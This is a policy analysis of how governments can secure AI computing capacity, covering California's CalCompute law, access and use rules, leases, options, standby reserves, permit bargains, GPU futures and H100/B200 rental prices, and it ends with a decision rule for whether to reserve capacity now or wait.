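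SB 53 did, however, settle whether to own or rent the hardware. It requires a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. The volunteers' work plan includes working out when owning becomes cheaper than renting, but the Legislature chose ownership, which is expensive to reverse, before anyone had analysed the cost. It also wanted the same early report to include a process for choosing users, although that could have waited.

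Nearly 34 months after Wiener first proposed it, CalCompute has no GPUs. Nobody has measured how much research Californians could not do as a result. Some colleges are meanwhile setting up their own data centres (Echelman, 2026, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*), and the University of California and the community colleges are discussing expanding such alternatives to commercial AI. These projects help students and staff, but they may do little for the non-profits and community groups that CalCompute is also meant to serve.

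California's other technology projects suggest that planning takes little money but a lot of time. The Senate committee's agenda describes five state projects with a total cost of more than $542 million. Planning took an average of 2.5 years and cost an average of $3.1 million per project, or about 3 per cent of the total. The state's Office of Data and Innovation estimated that its own method could have cut the planning to six months, though it was asking for more staff at the time. If the Legislature funded CalCompute from July 2027, the state would be ready to buy in about January 2030 if planning took 2.5 years, or in January 2028 if it took six months.

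The funding condition is the worst part of SB 53's design. Legislators will want a cost estimate before they pay for a cluster, but the consortium that would prepare the estimate cannot exist until they appropriate money. The law sets no minimum, so a small sum for the consortium alone would probably have been enough to start it.

### Objections to buying before the rules exist

Officials who have bought a cluster may approve weak projects to avoid the embarrassment of idle machines, and can then point to those projects as proof that the country needed the cluster. One remedy is a right to resell unused capacity, and a market for this has begun to appear. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) advertises an auction of H100 capacity by the week and promises a standing offer to buy back unused hours.

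Resale works best for standard, unclassified machines while GPUs are scarce. But demand from public bodies and companies could easily fall at the same time, forcing the government to sell cheaply. It would also have trouble selling time on a classified cluster to anyone without clearance. Still, a low price for unused hours is better than none, and resale gives officials an alternative to inventing projects. Only the government should have the right to resell. Davies and Vipra list a ban on resale among the conditions of India's programme, and such a ban makes sense for recipients, who could otherwise turn a research subsidy into cash.

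An expiry date would also limit the pressure. The reservation would end on a fixed day unless officials renewed it, and to renew it they would have to show that people were using it well. This is easy to arrange for rented capacity, but it does much less for chips the government owns, since most of the money is already spent. In either case, managers might fill the last few months with poor projects to improve the usage figures.

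Critics also worry that early users will take most of the benefit. Davies and Vipra use the term "value capture" for the risk that public investment in computing mainly serves private interests, either because companies use the machines or because they commercialise the research. The first applicants are likely to be well-staffed laboratories and companies with projects ready to run. If the operator waits a year to write permanent rules, the people it consults will already depend on the existing arrangement.

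Default access rules can reduce this problem if they apply from the first day. EuroHPC reserves half of its resources for researchers based in the European Union and lets member states control the rest. According to Nagar and Eaves, companies can also take part if they commit to publishing their results. A reserved share is simple to enforce. The publication requirement probably achieves less, because a company can publish a paper and still keep the profit. Davies and Vipra found that few programmes ask for a share of profits or equity.

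Short allocations would stop the first users from keeping their time indefinitely, but the same well-staffed laboratories could win again in the next round. Smaller organisations often need help with software and skills before they can use a cluster properly. SB 53 sensibly addresses this by making support and training staff part of CalCompute.

The objection about surveillance and military use is harder to answer. In a crisis, a defence or police agency could easily ask for spare time on a civilian cluster. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the chip shortage probably helped the company get its ban on using the model on Americans' data. An agency with plenty of GPUs and a good open-weight model would not need an agreement with an AI company, so no company could insist on such a ban.

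The UC CalCompute Coalition draws the opposite lesson from the same dispute. It argues that the Pentagon could switch from Anthropic to OpenAI in an afternoon because a few companies hold nearly all the infrastructure, and that a public alternative would protect civil liberties. A university cluster with published rules might well give Californians more say over AI. But it would not have stopped the Pentagon from switching, and public ownership alone does not restrict how a public owner uses its computing power.

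Rules on suppliers don't govern what a state agency does with its own machines either. For example, a March 2026 order from the Governor of California (2026) called for recommendations to keep the state from contracting with entities that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties, including through surveillance.

The critics are right that rules on surveillance and military work should come before the contract. Delivery does take long enough for a legislature to write the rules before the machine opens, as supporters of early purchase can reply, but an agency that expects to benefit from the lack of rules has every reason to delay them. Resale rights and expiry dates do nothing about this problem. A better remedy is to ban surveillance and military work on a civilian cluster from the start and let only the legislature lift the ban, so that the agency has to make its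 case in public. Even a legal ban depends on checks that outsiders cannot carry out on a classified system.

### The smallest set of rules before signing

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified eight principles common among communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to shared AI resources, including computing power. The comparison is reasonable because nobody else can use a GPU during the hours that one researcher is using it. Four of the principles are useful before a purchase: clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitoring, penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence, and a cheap way to settle disputes. Another, that users should help to change the rules, can wait until there are users.

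Together with the decisions that the purchase fixes, these suggest six rules:

1. A statement of purpose names the main classes of user and type of work, in enough detail to choose the chips, network, site and security level.
2. One organisation is responsible for running the cluster, with a budget for electricity and support staff for the whole contract.
3. The contract states its length, what it costs to cancel and whether the government can sublet, and a named official has the power to do either.
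4. A default allocation reserves a share of time for public-interest users and makes every grant of time expire. The default itself lapses after a year, so that the operator has to replace it with something better.
5. The legislature bans specified uses, and only the legislature can lift the ban.
6. The operator logs who uses the machine and for what. An outside auditor with the necessary clearance can read the logs and suspend a user, first briefly and then for longer, and the user can appeal.

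## Ways to secure capacity before it is needed

A government that has settled its basic rules can secure capacity in five main ways. It can own a cluster, lease one for several years, pay for an option to rent one later, agree with other owners to use theirs in an emergency, or demand part of a new data centre in return for land, power or permits. These differ mainly in who pays for the machines when the government does not need them.

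### Owning and leasing

A government that owns a cluster pays for nearly all of it before anyone can use it. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the cost of building a data centre with H100s at about $45,000 per GPU in 2024. That is $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity adds about 5 per cent. On those figures, 10,000 GPUs would cost $450 million to install and less than $6 million a year to power. Staff and repairs would cost extra.

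Switching off an idle cluster saves hardly any money, so the government might as well lend it to researchers until something more urgent comes up. The operator can then move the urgent work to the front of the queue without asking a supplier. Ownership fails if the chips are the wrong type, or if they age before the urgent work arrives and nobody has budgeted for new ones. The government could try to sell them. Kutler (2026) reports in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* that a trading platform called Compute Exchange opened a market for older Nvidia GPUs in July 2026, but a seller offering 10,000 at once would be unlikely to get a good price.

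Under a take-or-pay lease, the supplier buys the hardware and the government pays a fixed rent for several years, whether or not it uses the machines. Suppose it leases 1,000 GPUs at an illustrative rate of $3 per GPU-hour. It would pay $26.3 million a year for 8.76 million GPU-hours. If the chips do useful work half the time, each useful GPU-hour costs $6. The government can use the machines as soon as it needs them, but until then they sit idle unless its own researchers have work for them or the contract allows subletting.

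A lease spares the government the initial outlay, but the government may still be paying the original price when the chips are outdated. The supplier could also go bankrupt, and if it borrowed money against the GPUs, its lenders may have a claim on them. In the United States, federal officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated. A long lease there therefore needs either full funding at the start or a clause that ends it if Congress stops funding it, and a supplier will charge extra for that clause.

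### Options

With an option, the government pays a fee now for the right, but not the obligation, to rent capacity later at a fixed price. Suppose it pays $2.6 million, a tenth of the yearly rent in the example above, for the right to rent the same 1,000 GPUs for a year at $3 an hour. If the market price has risen to $5 by then, the government saves $17.5 million on the rent, or $14.9 million after the fee. If the market price has dropped to $2, the government rents at that price and loses only the fee.

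Such a low fee is realistic only if somebody else uses the GPUs in the meantime. A supplier that kept them idle would lose up to $26.3 million a year in rent and would want roughly that much from the government, so a lease would be a better deal for the government. The supplier could instead rent the GPUs at a discount to customers who agree to leave at short notice. Or it could promise GPUs that it has not installed yet, but then the government would bear the risk of construction delays.

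A supplier has the most reason to break its promise when GPUs are scarce, which is when the government needs them. If the market price is $5, refusing to supply at $3 would earn the supplier an extra $17.5 million over the year, so the penalty for refusing must be larger. Even a large penalty only gives the government money, and there may be no GPUs to buy with it. The contract should therefore name particular machines and let the government inspect them.

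### The COVID-19 consortium

Under a standby agreement, a government can call on computers that their owners normally use for something else. The United States tried a version of this in March 2020, when federal agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers time on supercomputers. The fullest account is *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies.

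Members offered time on machines they already ran. The consortium had a working procedure within a week, mainly because it used the NSF's existing tools for handling proposals. Researchers applied through a single website. Reviewers assessed the proposals, and the consortium matched the successful ones to suitable machines and helped the researchers get started. By October 2021 it had 43 members from many countries and had reviewed more than 180 proposals. Over 100 projects were running or finished, on subjects ranging from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

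Together, the members' machines could perform more than 600 million billion calculations a second (600 petaflops). If that figure refers to the high-precision arithmetic typically used in scientific simulation, about 9,000 H100s would match it, which is a small number by the standards of frontier AI.

The consortium's pandemic work also delayed other research and added to staff's normal workloads, neither of which appeared in any budget. Because the members had signed no formal agreements, the consortium accepted only work that researchers could publish, which limited its help to companies developing treatments. The National Science and Technology Council says the consortium could have done more for patient care and epidemiology by involving the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) earlier.

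The blueprint calls the consortium a success, though several of its writers worked for the NSF, whose procedures the consortium used. The number of projects is weak evidence of success, since some researchers might have found computer time elsewhere. The speed is more impressive because it shows that organisations with running machines and an existing review system can redirect computing in days, faster than any purchase could supply it.

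### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The blueprint proposes a permanent version of the consortium, called the National Strategic Computing Reserve, to be used in emergencies such as pandemics, hurricanes and chemical spills. A programme office would sign agreements with the owners of computers, write criteria for switching the reserve on and off, and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would oversee the office and approve activation.

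Once the reserve was active, researchers would apply for time much as they did in 2020. They would have to explain how they would make their data and code public. But the reserve is also supposed to support confidential work, including cyber security and defence, because the consortium could not. The blueprint does not explain how confidential projects would meet the release requirement, and a real reserve would probably need separate rules for them.

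The office and the software platform that links the different machines would each cost about $2 million a year. Most of the money would go on extra capacity. The National Science and Technology Council estimates, from similar arrangements at federal agencies, that an agency would need 20 per cent more computing. For an agency that spends $100 million a year on computing, that means another $20 million a year.

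One way to spend this money is to pay for extra capacity in a federally funded system when its owner installs it. The owner uses the extra capacity for its own work in normal times, and in return promises the reserve a much larger part of the system in an emergency. Suppose a laboratory would have bought 100 units of computing, and the reserve pays for 20 more. If the reserve then takes 60 units for six months in an emergency, the laboratory's usual researchers have 60 left, 40 fewer than they would have had without the deal. The extra 20 units make up for that loss in one year of normal service, so the researchers get more computing overall if such emergencies are rare.

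Private companies have less reason to join. The government asked for public comments on the idea in December 2020 and received seven responses. One came from the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sent none in their own names, although a reserve for AI work would very likely need their data centres.

The blueprint compares the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which also inspired the wartime compute reserve that the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed in 2026. Airlines commit aircraft to the fleet by contract, and in return they can compete for the Pentagon's peacetime transport business. Airlines want that business, but a cloud company that already has more customers than its GPUs can serve doesn't need another. An airliner can also carry soldiers much as it carries tourists, whereas researchers who move to an unfamiliar cluster must first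 install their software and transfer their data.

The reserve currently consists of a pilot programme office. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks, lists the office's members as the Defense Department, the Army, the Energy Department's Office of Science, the NIH, the NSF and NITRD's own coordination office. The list includes no companies. It also omits the CDC and FEMA, even though their late involvement was one of the consortium's acknowledged weaknesses. NITRD does not mention any committed computing capacity, and it describes the office as "an initiative to envision a pathway" to rapid access, which sounds like an early stage of planning.

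NITRD now cites the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's store of medicines and medical equipment, as the inspiration for the reserve. This comparison has the same flaw as OpenAI's comparison to the petroleum reserve, because computing time can't be stored.

The office has completed a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined emergency. The report on it is dated December 2024. Such an exercise can reveal that two agencies both expect to be in charge, but it does not test whether an epidemic model will run on an unfamiliar cluster. The blueprint called for yearly exercises that also tested the software and the machines. After the tabletop exercise, NITRD lists only a workshop in March 2025. If another pandemic began now, the agencies would probably have to improvise again, though some of the officials have rehearsed together.

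### When every provider is sold out

The consortium's members freed up capacity by postponing other work rather than relying on idle computers. A government can do the same with its own clusters, however tight the market is. Public machines are therefore the most dependable part of a standby reserve, but there are few of them.

A cloud company that has sold all its GPU capacity can make room only by interrupting a customer. This is often technically possible, because training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. A developer can pause a run and resume it later, losing perhaps a few hours' work. Since research and training take up a large share of a developer's capacity, much of the work on frontier clusters could probably wait a few days. Interrupting inference is worse, because the public would lose the service immediately.

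The harder problem is that the provider's customers also have contracts for the GPUs, so a standby agreement works only if the provider writes a right of interruption into those contracts when it signs them. Customers will want a discount in return. The government could cover the discount every year and pay compensation whenever it used the right. If the discount were 10 per cent, standby access to the 1,000 GPUs in the earlier example would cost $2.6 million a year. A developer racing its competitors might refuse any reasonable discount, so the reserve would then have to rely on customers with less urgent work.

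Some emergencies would also increase everyone else's need for computing. In a large cyber attack, banks and hospitals would want GPUs for their own defence, and the government could do harm by taking them. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips, so a customer whose work was interrupted might wait a long time for replacement GPUs. The agreement should therefore specify whose work stops first and for how long.

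A standby reserve can work in a sold-out market if enough customers have agreed in their contracts to give up capacity when the government needs it. A general promise of cooperation from the cloud companies would probably achieve little. Without these interruption clauses, the government would have to ask for favours or use legal compulsion, such as a rated order, which a supplier must fill ahead of its other customers' orders.

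### A share of capacity in return for land, power or permits

Governments control several things that data centre companies need, such as permits, and can attach conditions to them. IFP proposed in 2025 that the United States create Special Compute Zones, areas where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, companies would invest in protecting their AI technology from theft, especially by state-backed Chinese hackers. IFP argues that developers neglect such protection because any company that spent enough on it would fall behind its rivals.

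The deal IFP outlines includes no public share of the computing capacity, but a government could use the same bargaining position to ask for one. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 5-gigawatt zone would hold about 3.3 million chips. A 1 per cent public share would be about 33,000 chips, more than six times the size of the NAIRR pilot, though the zone's chips would probably be newer and each need more power.

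The government's bargaining position depends on how much time it can save the company. According to IFP, a new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. If chips are useful for four years, a company that gives up 5 per cent of them for their whole life loses as much computing capacity as if it lost the entire cluster for 2.4 months. A company with chips ready to install should accept that loss in exchange for opening a year earlier, unless it can build as quickly elsewhere.

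*Securing Infrastructure Before You Need It*, an unsigned proposal for American cities, contains a model permit clause that would require the owner of a new data centre to reserve a percentage of its GPU capacity, or a fixed number of GPU-hours a month, for the city's public-interest work. The right would survive a sale of the data centre, and the operator would have to guarantee a minimum uptime. The parties would settle the types of work and the access rules in a later agreement, which they would have to sign before the city allowed the building to open.

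That last condition is clever because it lets the city secure capacity early without giving up its bargaining power over the details. The choice between a percentage and a number of hours also matters. If the operator replaces its GPUs, a city with 1 per cent of total capacity gets 1 per cent of the new machines, while a city with a fixed number of hours could be left with the oldest chips in the building unless the later agreement sets a hardware standard.

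The company pays for this by giving up revenue, and the public also pays if it supplies land or power below the market price. The clause does not cover hours the city leaves unused. The city could let the operator sell those hours in return for a share of the proceeds, which would suit a city that has not yet decided what to run.

The proposal's economic argument is less convincing. It treats per-request fees for a commercial model as a permanent cost, and suggests that a city could train a model once and use it for decades. Few cities would want to use a ten-year-old model. A city would also need staff who can run a model on the reserved GPUs, which takes much more expertise than using a commercial API.

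Companies can refuse such a clause and build in the next town, so a national government probably has more bargaining power than a city. IFP points out that even countries face competition, since the Gulf states offer developers cheap energy and large investments. The proposal compares reserved GPUs to the traffic studies and stormwater works that cities already require, but those address problems the building causes. In the United States, the Supreme Court requires permit conditions to be related, and roughly proportional, to a project's effects, and a demand for GPU time might fail that test. A government that leases out its own land or lends money for a power plant has a stronger legal position, because the company is free to decline the deal.

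### Futures that protect a budget

A futures contract on GPU rental prices can protect a public body against rising prices, but it doesn't secure any capacity. In August 2026, CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced two such contracts with Silicon Data, a company that publishes GPU rental prices. One tracks the rental price of the H100, and the other tracks the rental price of the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Each contract represents a month's rent for one chip (CME Group, 2026).

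Suppose an agency expects to rent 1,000 H100s for one month next year, or about 730,000 GPU-hours. It buys 1,000 futures contracts at $3 an hour, which fixes its total cost at $2.19 million. If the price rises to $5, the agency pays $3.65 million in rent but gains $1.46 million on the futures. If the price falls to $2, it saves $730,000 on rent and loses the same amount on the futures.

The contracts are cash-settled, so when they expire the exchange pays or collects the difference and delivers no computing. If the market has sold out, the agency has $1.46 million but no GPUs. It also needs cash from the start, because a futures exchange requires a deposit and collects losses daily. An agency still waiting for its appropriation probably could not pay.

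The hedge works only if the index follows the price the agency actually pays, which is uncertain. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, notes in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that buyers and sellers mostly agree GPU prices in private, and that these prices vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. The price of a classified cluster may move quite differently from any public index.

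Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, announced a competing plan in May 2026 with Ornn, another publisher of GPU prices. ICE (2026) describes Ornn's index as the first built only from completed transactions. It may cover several types of GPU, including the H100, H200 and B200. These contracts are also cash-settled. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) lists Architect as a third company with a rival contract and a different benchmark. A buyer would therefore have to choose the index closest to its own costs.

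CME planned to start trading the contracts on 5 October 2026 but did not, so they have no trading volume. The CFTC had extended its review by 45 days on 21 September because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, also reported that CME would not have approval in time.

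The CFTC's request for comment drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). In late October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). On 4 November, CME agreed to extend the review by 60 days, so trading cannot begin before early 2027 (金融界, 2026, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*). CME agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract during the extension. In August, Duffy had complained that Kalshi, a prediction market, was offering a similar product while CME's contract faced a long review (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*).

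The regulator is mainly worried about manipulation. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that an index based on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because there are so few trades that moving the price costs little. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create an appearance of demand. A public buyer's hedge would pay out too little if somebody pushed the index down just before settlement.

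Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, says that Silicon Data's indices are "robust" and hard to manipulate. But DRW has invested in Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts, and Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, which supplies some of the index's data. CME's venture fund has also invested in Silicon Data. These connections are a good reason for the CFTC to examine the index carefully, though they don't mean it is wrong.

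A futures market could still help public users indirectly. Lenders could use it to protect themselves against a fall in the value of the GPUs they finance, which might make loans cheaper and lead companies to install more GPUs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get access to computing power. Futures that deliver GPU time would help these users more directly, but the CFTC expects most contracts to be cash-settled at first because delivery is difficult. An exchange would also have to define a standard unit of computing before it could offer delivery.

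### The forms compared

The table covers the case where GPUs are scarce when the government needs them. Its entries are judgements, and a carefully written contract could improve several of them.

| Form | Cost | Speed once the need arises | Certainty of access | Security | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Very high at the start; idle time saves little | Hours or days if the cluster is running | High | Strongest, if the site has the right accreditation | Poor; the government must sell used chips |
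| Take-or-pay lease | Full rent throughout, used or not | Hours or days once the lease has begun | High unless the supplier fails | Depends on the supplier's site | Poor without a right to cancel or sublet |
| Option | A fee, then rent if the government goes ahead | As long as the notice period | Moderate; the supplier may gain by refusing | Needs accreditation before the call | Good; the government lets it lapse |
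| Standby agreement | About 20 per cent extra capacity on public machines; a yearly payment for commercial ones | Days if the parties have practised | High on public machines; low on commercial ones without interruption clauses | Needs accreditation before the call | Good |
| Share of a new data centre | Little cash, but the public gives up land, power or bargaining power | Years until the site opens, then days | Moderate; depends on enforcement | Usually an ordinary commercial site | Good for future use, but the permit is already spent |
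| Cash-settled futures | A deposit, plus losses if prices fall | No capacity at any speed | None | Not applicable | Good if enough people trade them |

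## Buying now or waiting

Whichever form a government chooses, it also has to decide when to sign. The price of renting an H100 for a year fell by more than 40 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025, then regained about half the loss by April 2026. Depending on the month, an agency that needed a large cluster could have lost tens of millions of dollars by committing too early or waiting too long.

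### Contract, spot and advertised prices

A contract price is what a customer and a supplier agree in private for a fixed term, typically a few months to five years. A spot price is the current price of spare capacity available immediately, and it can change hourly. An advertised price is what a cloud company lists publicly for on-demand capacity.

Prices for the same chip can differ widely. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot B200s in early 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing, put its general index for the B200 at $3.68 in April.

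Advertised prices are a particularly poor guide to a shortage. Suppliers usually keep them unchanged for months, so when demand rises, the GPUs run out before the price changes. Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures cover different suppliers and dates, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of the usual discount.

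Contracts account for most GPU rentals by value, and a government reserving thousands of GPUs would almost certainly negotiate one. Spot and advertised prices matter more to a ministry that has waited and needs GPUs within a week.

### The H100 from 2023 to April 2026

SemiAnalysis published the longest public record of H100 prices with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Each range in the table covers the middle half of the surveyed prices. The composite index mixes contract prices with advertised and market prices, and gives the largest cloud companies the most weight.

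| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | On-demand, per GPU-hour | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | No figure | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | No figure |

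Until late 2025, suppliers had plenty of GPUs and competed to keep them in use before newer chips arrived. Smaller companies did most of the price cutting. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had left their rates largely unchanged, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce, a market research firm.

Demand then caught up with supply. The midpoint of the one-year price range rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand capacity sold out in February. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), half the suppliers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

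An official who followed only the composite index would have seen prices fall slightly during these months, even though the shortage was the worst in two years.

SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in this market. But other evidence points the same way. In July, for example, Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of its most powerful Nvidia GPUs by 20 per cent, citing supply and demand, according to the newsletter ARPU.

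### Prices in late 2026

Rents for newer chips rose even faster. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) put Blackwell rents at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48 per cent in 60 days. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reported that by early December the B200 cost $6.62 an hour on SemiAnalysis' index and $8.92 on Ornn's. If the SemiAnalysis figure comes from the same series as April's $3.68, the price had risen by 80 per cent in eight months. The H200 rented for about $6.53 in late November. Even the H100 cost nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026).

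In late November, however, reports of falling GPU rents began to appear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". The Chinese news agency 财联社 relayed the report in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), putting the fall at 30 to 40 per cent within weeks for multi-year contracts on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

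Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents GPUs to other AI developers, cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers were already paying. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market price.

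The indexes differ on how far the decline has spread. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found a 10 per cent fall in contract prices for the newest Blackwell chips in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. In the same month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that rental prices for two Blackwell chips moved in opposite directions within one week.

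| What was measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts, some advanced chips (财联社) | A few weeks to late November | Down 30–40% |
| Contracts for B300 and GB300 (华尔街见闻) | November | Down 10% |
| Completed B300 rentals, Ornn (Parekh) | Mid-October to late November | Down 24% |
| On-demand B200, Ornn (财联社) | 8 to 24 November | Down 8.8% |
| Implied B200 price (EconoTimes) | Week to 28 November | Up 4.7% |
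| B200, Ornn (Сизов) | Three months to early December | Up 40% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis (Сизов) | Three months to early December | Up 20% |

Some of these figures are compatible, because a chip's price can fall 9 per cent in November and still be far higher than in August. The contract figures are harder to reconcile. According to SemiAnalysis, hardly anyone could sign a lease of under three years for most of 2026, because AI developers and large cloud companies had taken nearly all the new chips for five years. Quotes for shorter leases therefore came from very few deals. New supply for 2027 has revived this part of the market, and some of the November fall may be a correction of distorted prices.

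Ornn's head of markets called the fall in on-demand prices a one-time dip and linked it to new American export rules, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. The investor Michael Burry thinks the decline has only started, if the reports are accurate.

Cluster size seems to matter too. Musk said that clusters of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper while large, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He is not neutral, since SpaceX rents out GPUs and is also looking for more to rent, but his account fits the other evidence that the price cuts began with small clusters. A university consortium that wanted 2,000 GPUs could probably bargain in December 2026, though not in March. Buyers could even secure 20,000 GB300s for February 2027.

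### What 10,000 H100s would have cost

Ten thousand H100s supply 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. At $1.70 per GPU-hour, the middle of the October 2025 range, a one-year contract would have cost about $149 million. At $2.35, the middle of the March 2026 range, it would have cost about $206 million, so a government that waited those five months would have paid about $57 million more. Waiting would have cost more at any price within the two ranges, because the top of the October range was below the bottom of the March range.

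However, the early buyer's year would have started five months sooner. If an agency had no work for the GPUs until March 2026 and then needed them for 12 months, it would have had to sign a 17-month lease in October. At $1.70 that comes to $211 million, $5 million more than waiting. Paying for the idle months would have cancelled out the saving, unless the agency lent or sublet the GPUs until March or persuaded the supplier to start the lease later at October's price. The early lease would still have spared the agency a search for 10,000 GPUs in March, when suppliers were struggling to find 64.

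SemiAnalysis' prices also assume that the customer pays a quarter in advance, so the October buyer would have needed about $37 million before running its first job.

By contrast, a buyer in late 2023 would have saved money by waiting. The middle of the price range was then about $2.98 per GPU per hour, so renting 10,000 H100s for a year cost $261 million. Two years later, the same quantity cost $149 million.

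A long commitment would have made this much worse. Three years at $2.98 would have cost $782 million. A government that signed for one year at a time, renewing at $2.00 in late 2024 and at $1.70 in October 2025, would have paid $585 million. The three-year buyer might have negotiated a discount, but would have needed a price of about $2.22 to match that total. The government renewing each year was also lucky with its timing, since renewing in March 2026 would have cost much more.

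An agency with urgent work in late 2023 had good reason to sign a contract, although signing for three years would have been a mistake. The composite index then stood at $6.62, and a customer who rented from the big cloud companies without a contract could easily have paid twice the contract price.

### A rule for reserving or waiting

Officials who have to decide don't know what prices will do. They can still compare the expected results of reserving and waiting, using five quantities:

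- r is the price of a reserved GPU-hour.
- p is the chance that the government will need it.
- q is the chance that, if the need arises, no GPUs are available.
- s is the later price, if GPUs are available.
- v is the value to the public of an hour's use.

We assume for now that the government cannot resell unused hours. If it reserves capacity, it pays r in every case and gains v only if the need arises. The expected net gain is pv − r.

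If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the need arises. It can then rent capacity with probability 1 − q, for a gain of v − s, and otherwise gains nothing. The expected net gain is p(1 − q)(v − s), assuming v is greater than s.

Reserving is therefore better when pv − r is greater than p(1 − q)(v − s), which simplifies to:

r < p[(1 − q)s + qv]

The expression in square brackets is the value of a reserved hour once the government needs it. If GPUs are still on the market, the reservation saves the government the later price, s. If none are left, it lets the government do work worth v that it otherwise couldn't do.

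Suppose an hour of GPU time costs $2 to reserve now or $3 to buy later, is worth $10 to the government, and has a 40 per cent chance of being needed. If there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing will be available later, the expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10), or $2.60. This is more than the $2 reservation price, so the government should reserve. If the chance that nothing will be available is only 10 per cent, the expected cost of waiting falls to 0.4 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10), or $1.48, and the government should wait. The two options cost the same when that chance is about 29 per cent.

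Reserving 10,000 GPUs for a year would bring an expected gain of about $53 million in the first case and an expected loss of about $46 million in the second.

An expected price rise is a weak reason to reserve GPUs for an uncertain need. If GPUs will certainly be available later, q is zero and the rule reduces to r < ps. At $2 now and $3 later, reserving is worthwhile only if the chance of need is above 67 per cent. At the actual prices of October 2025 and March 2026, the chance must be above 72 per cent. Most of the case for reserving early comes from the risk that no GPUs will be available later.

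The calculation should use the chance that the market is sold out when the government needs capacity, which a cyber attack or a war could push far above the average. If the market is sold out 10 per cent of the time overall but 50 per cent of the time during such crises, the right figure is 50 per cent, which reverses the decision in the example.

Capacity that arrives too late also counts as unavailable. For a spy agency that would need more than a year to get an accredited site, q is close to 1. The rule then becomes r < pv, and in the example the agency could justify paying up to $4 an hour. The agencies in the 2026 shortage knew they would need the chips, so p was also close to 1.

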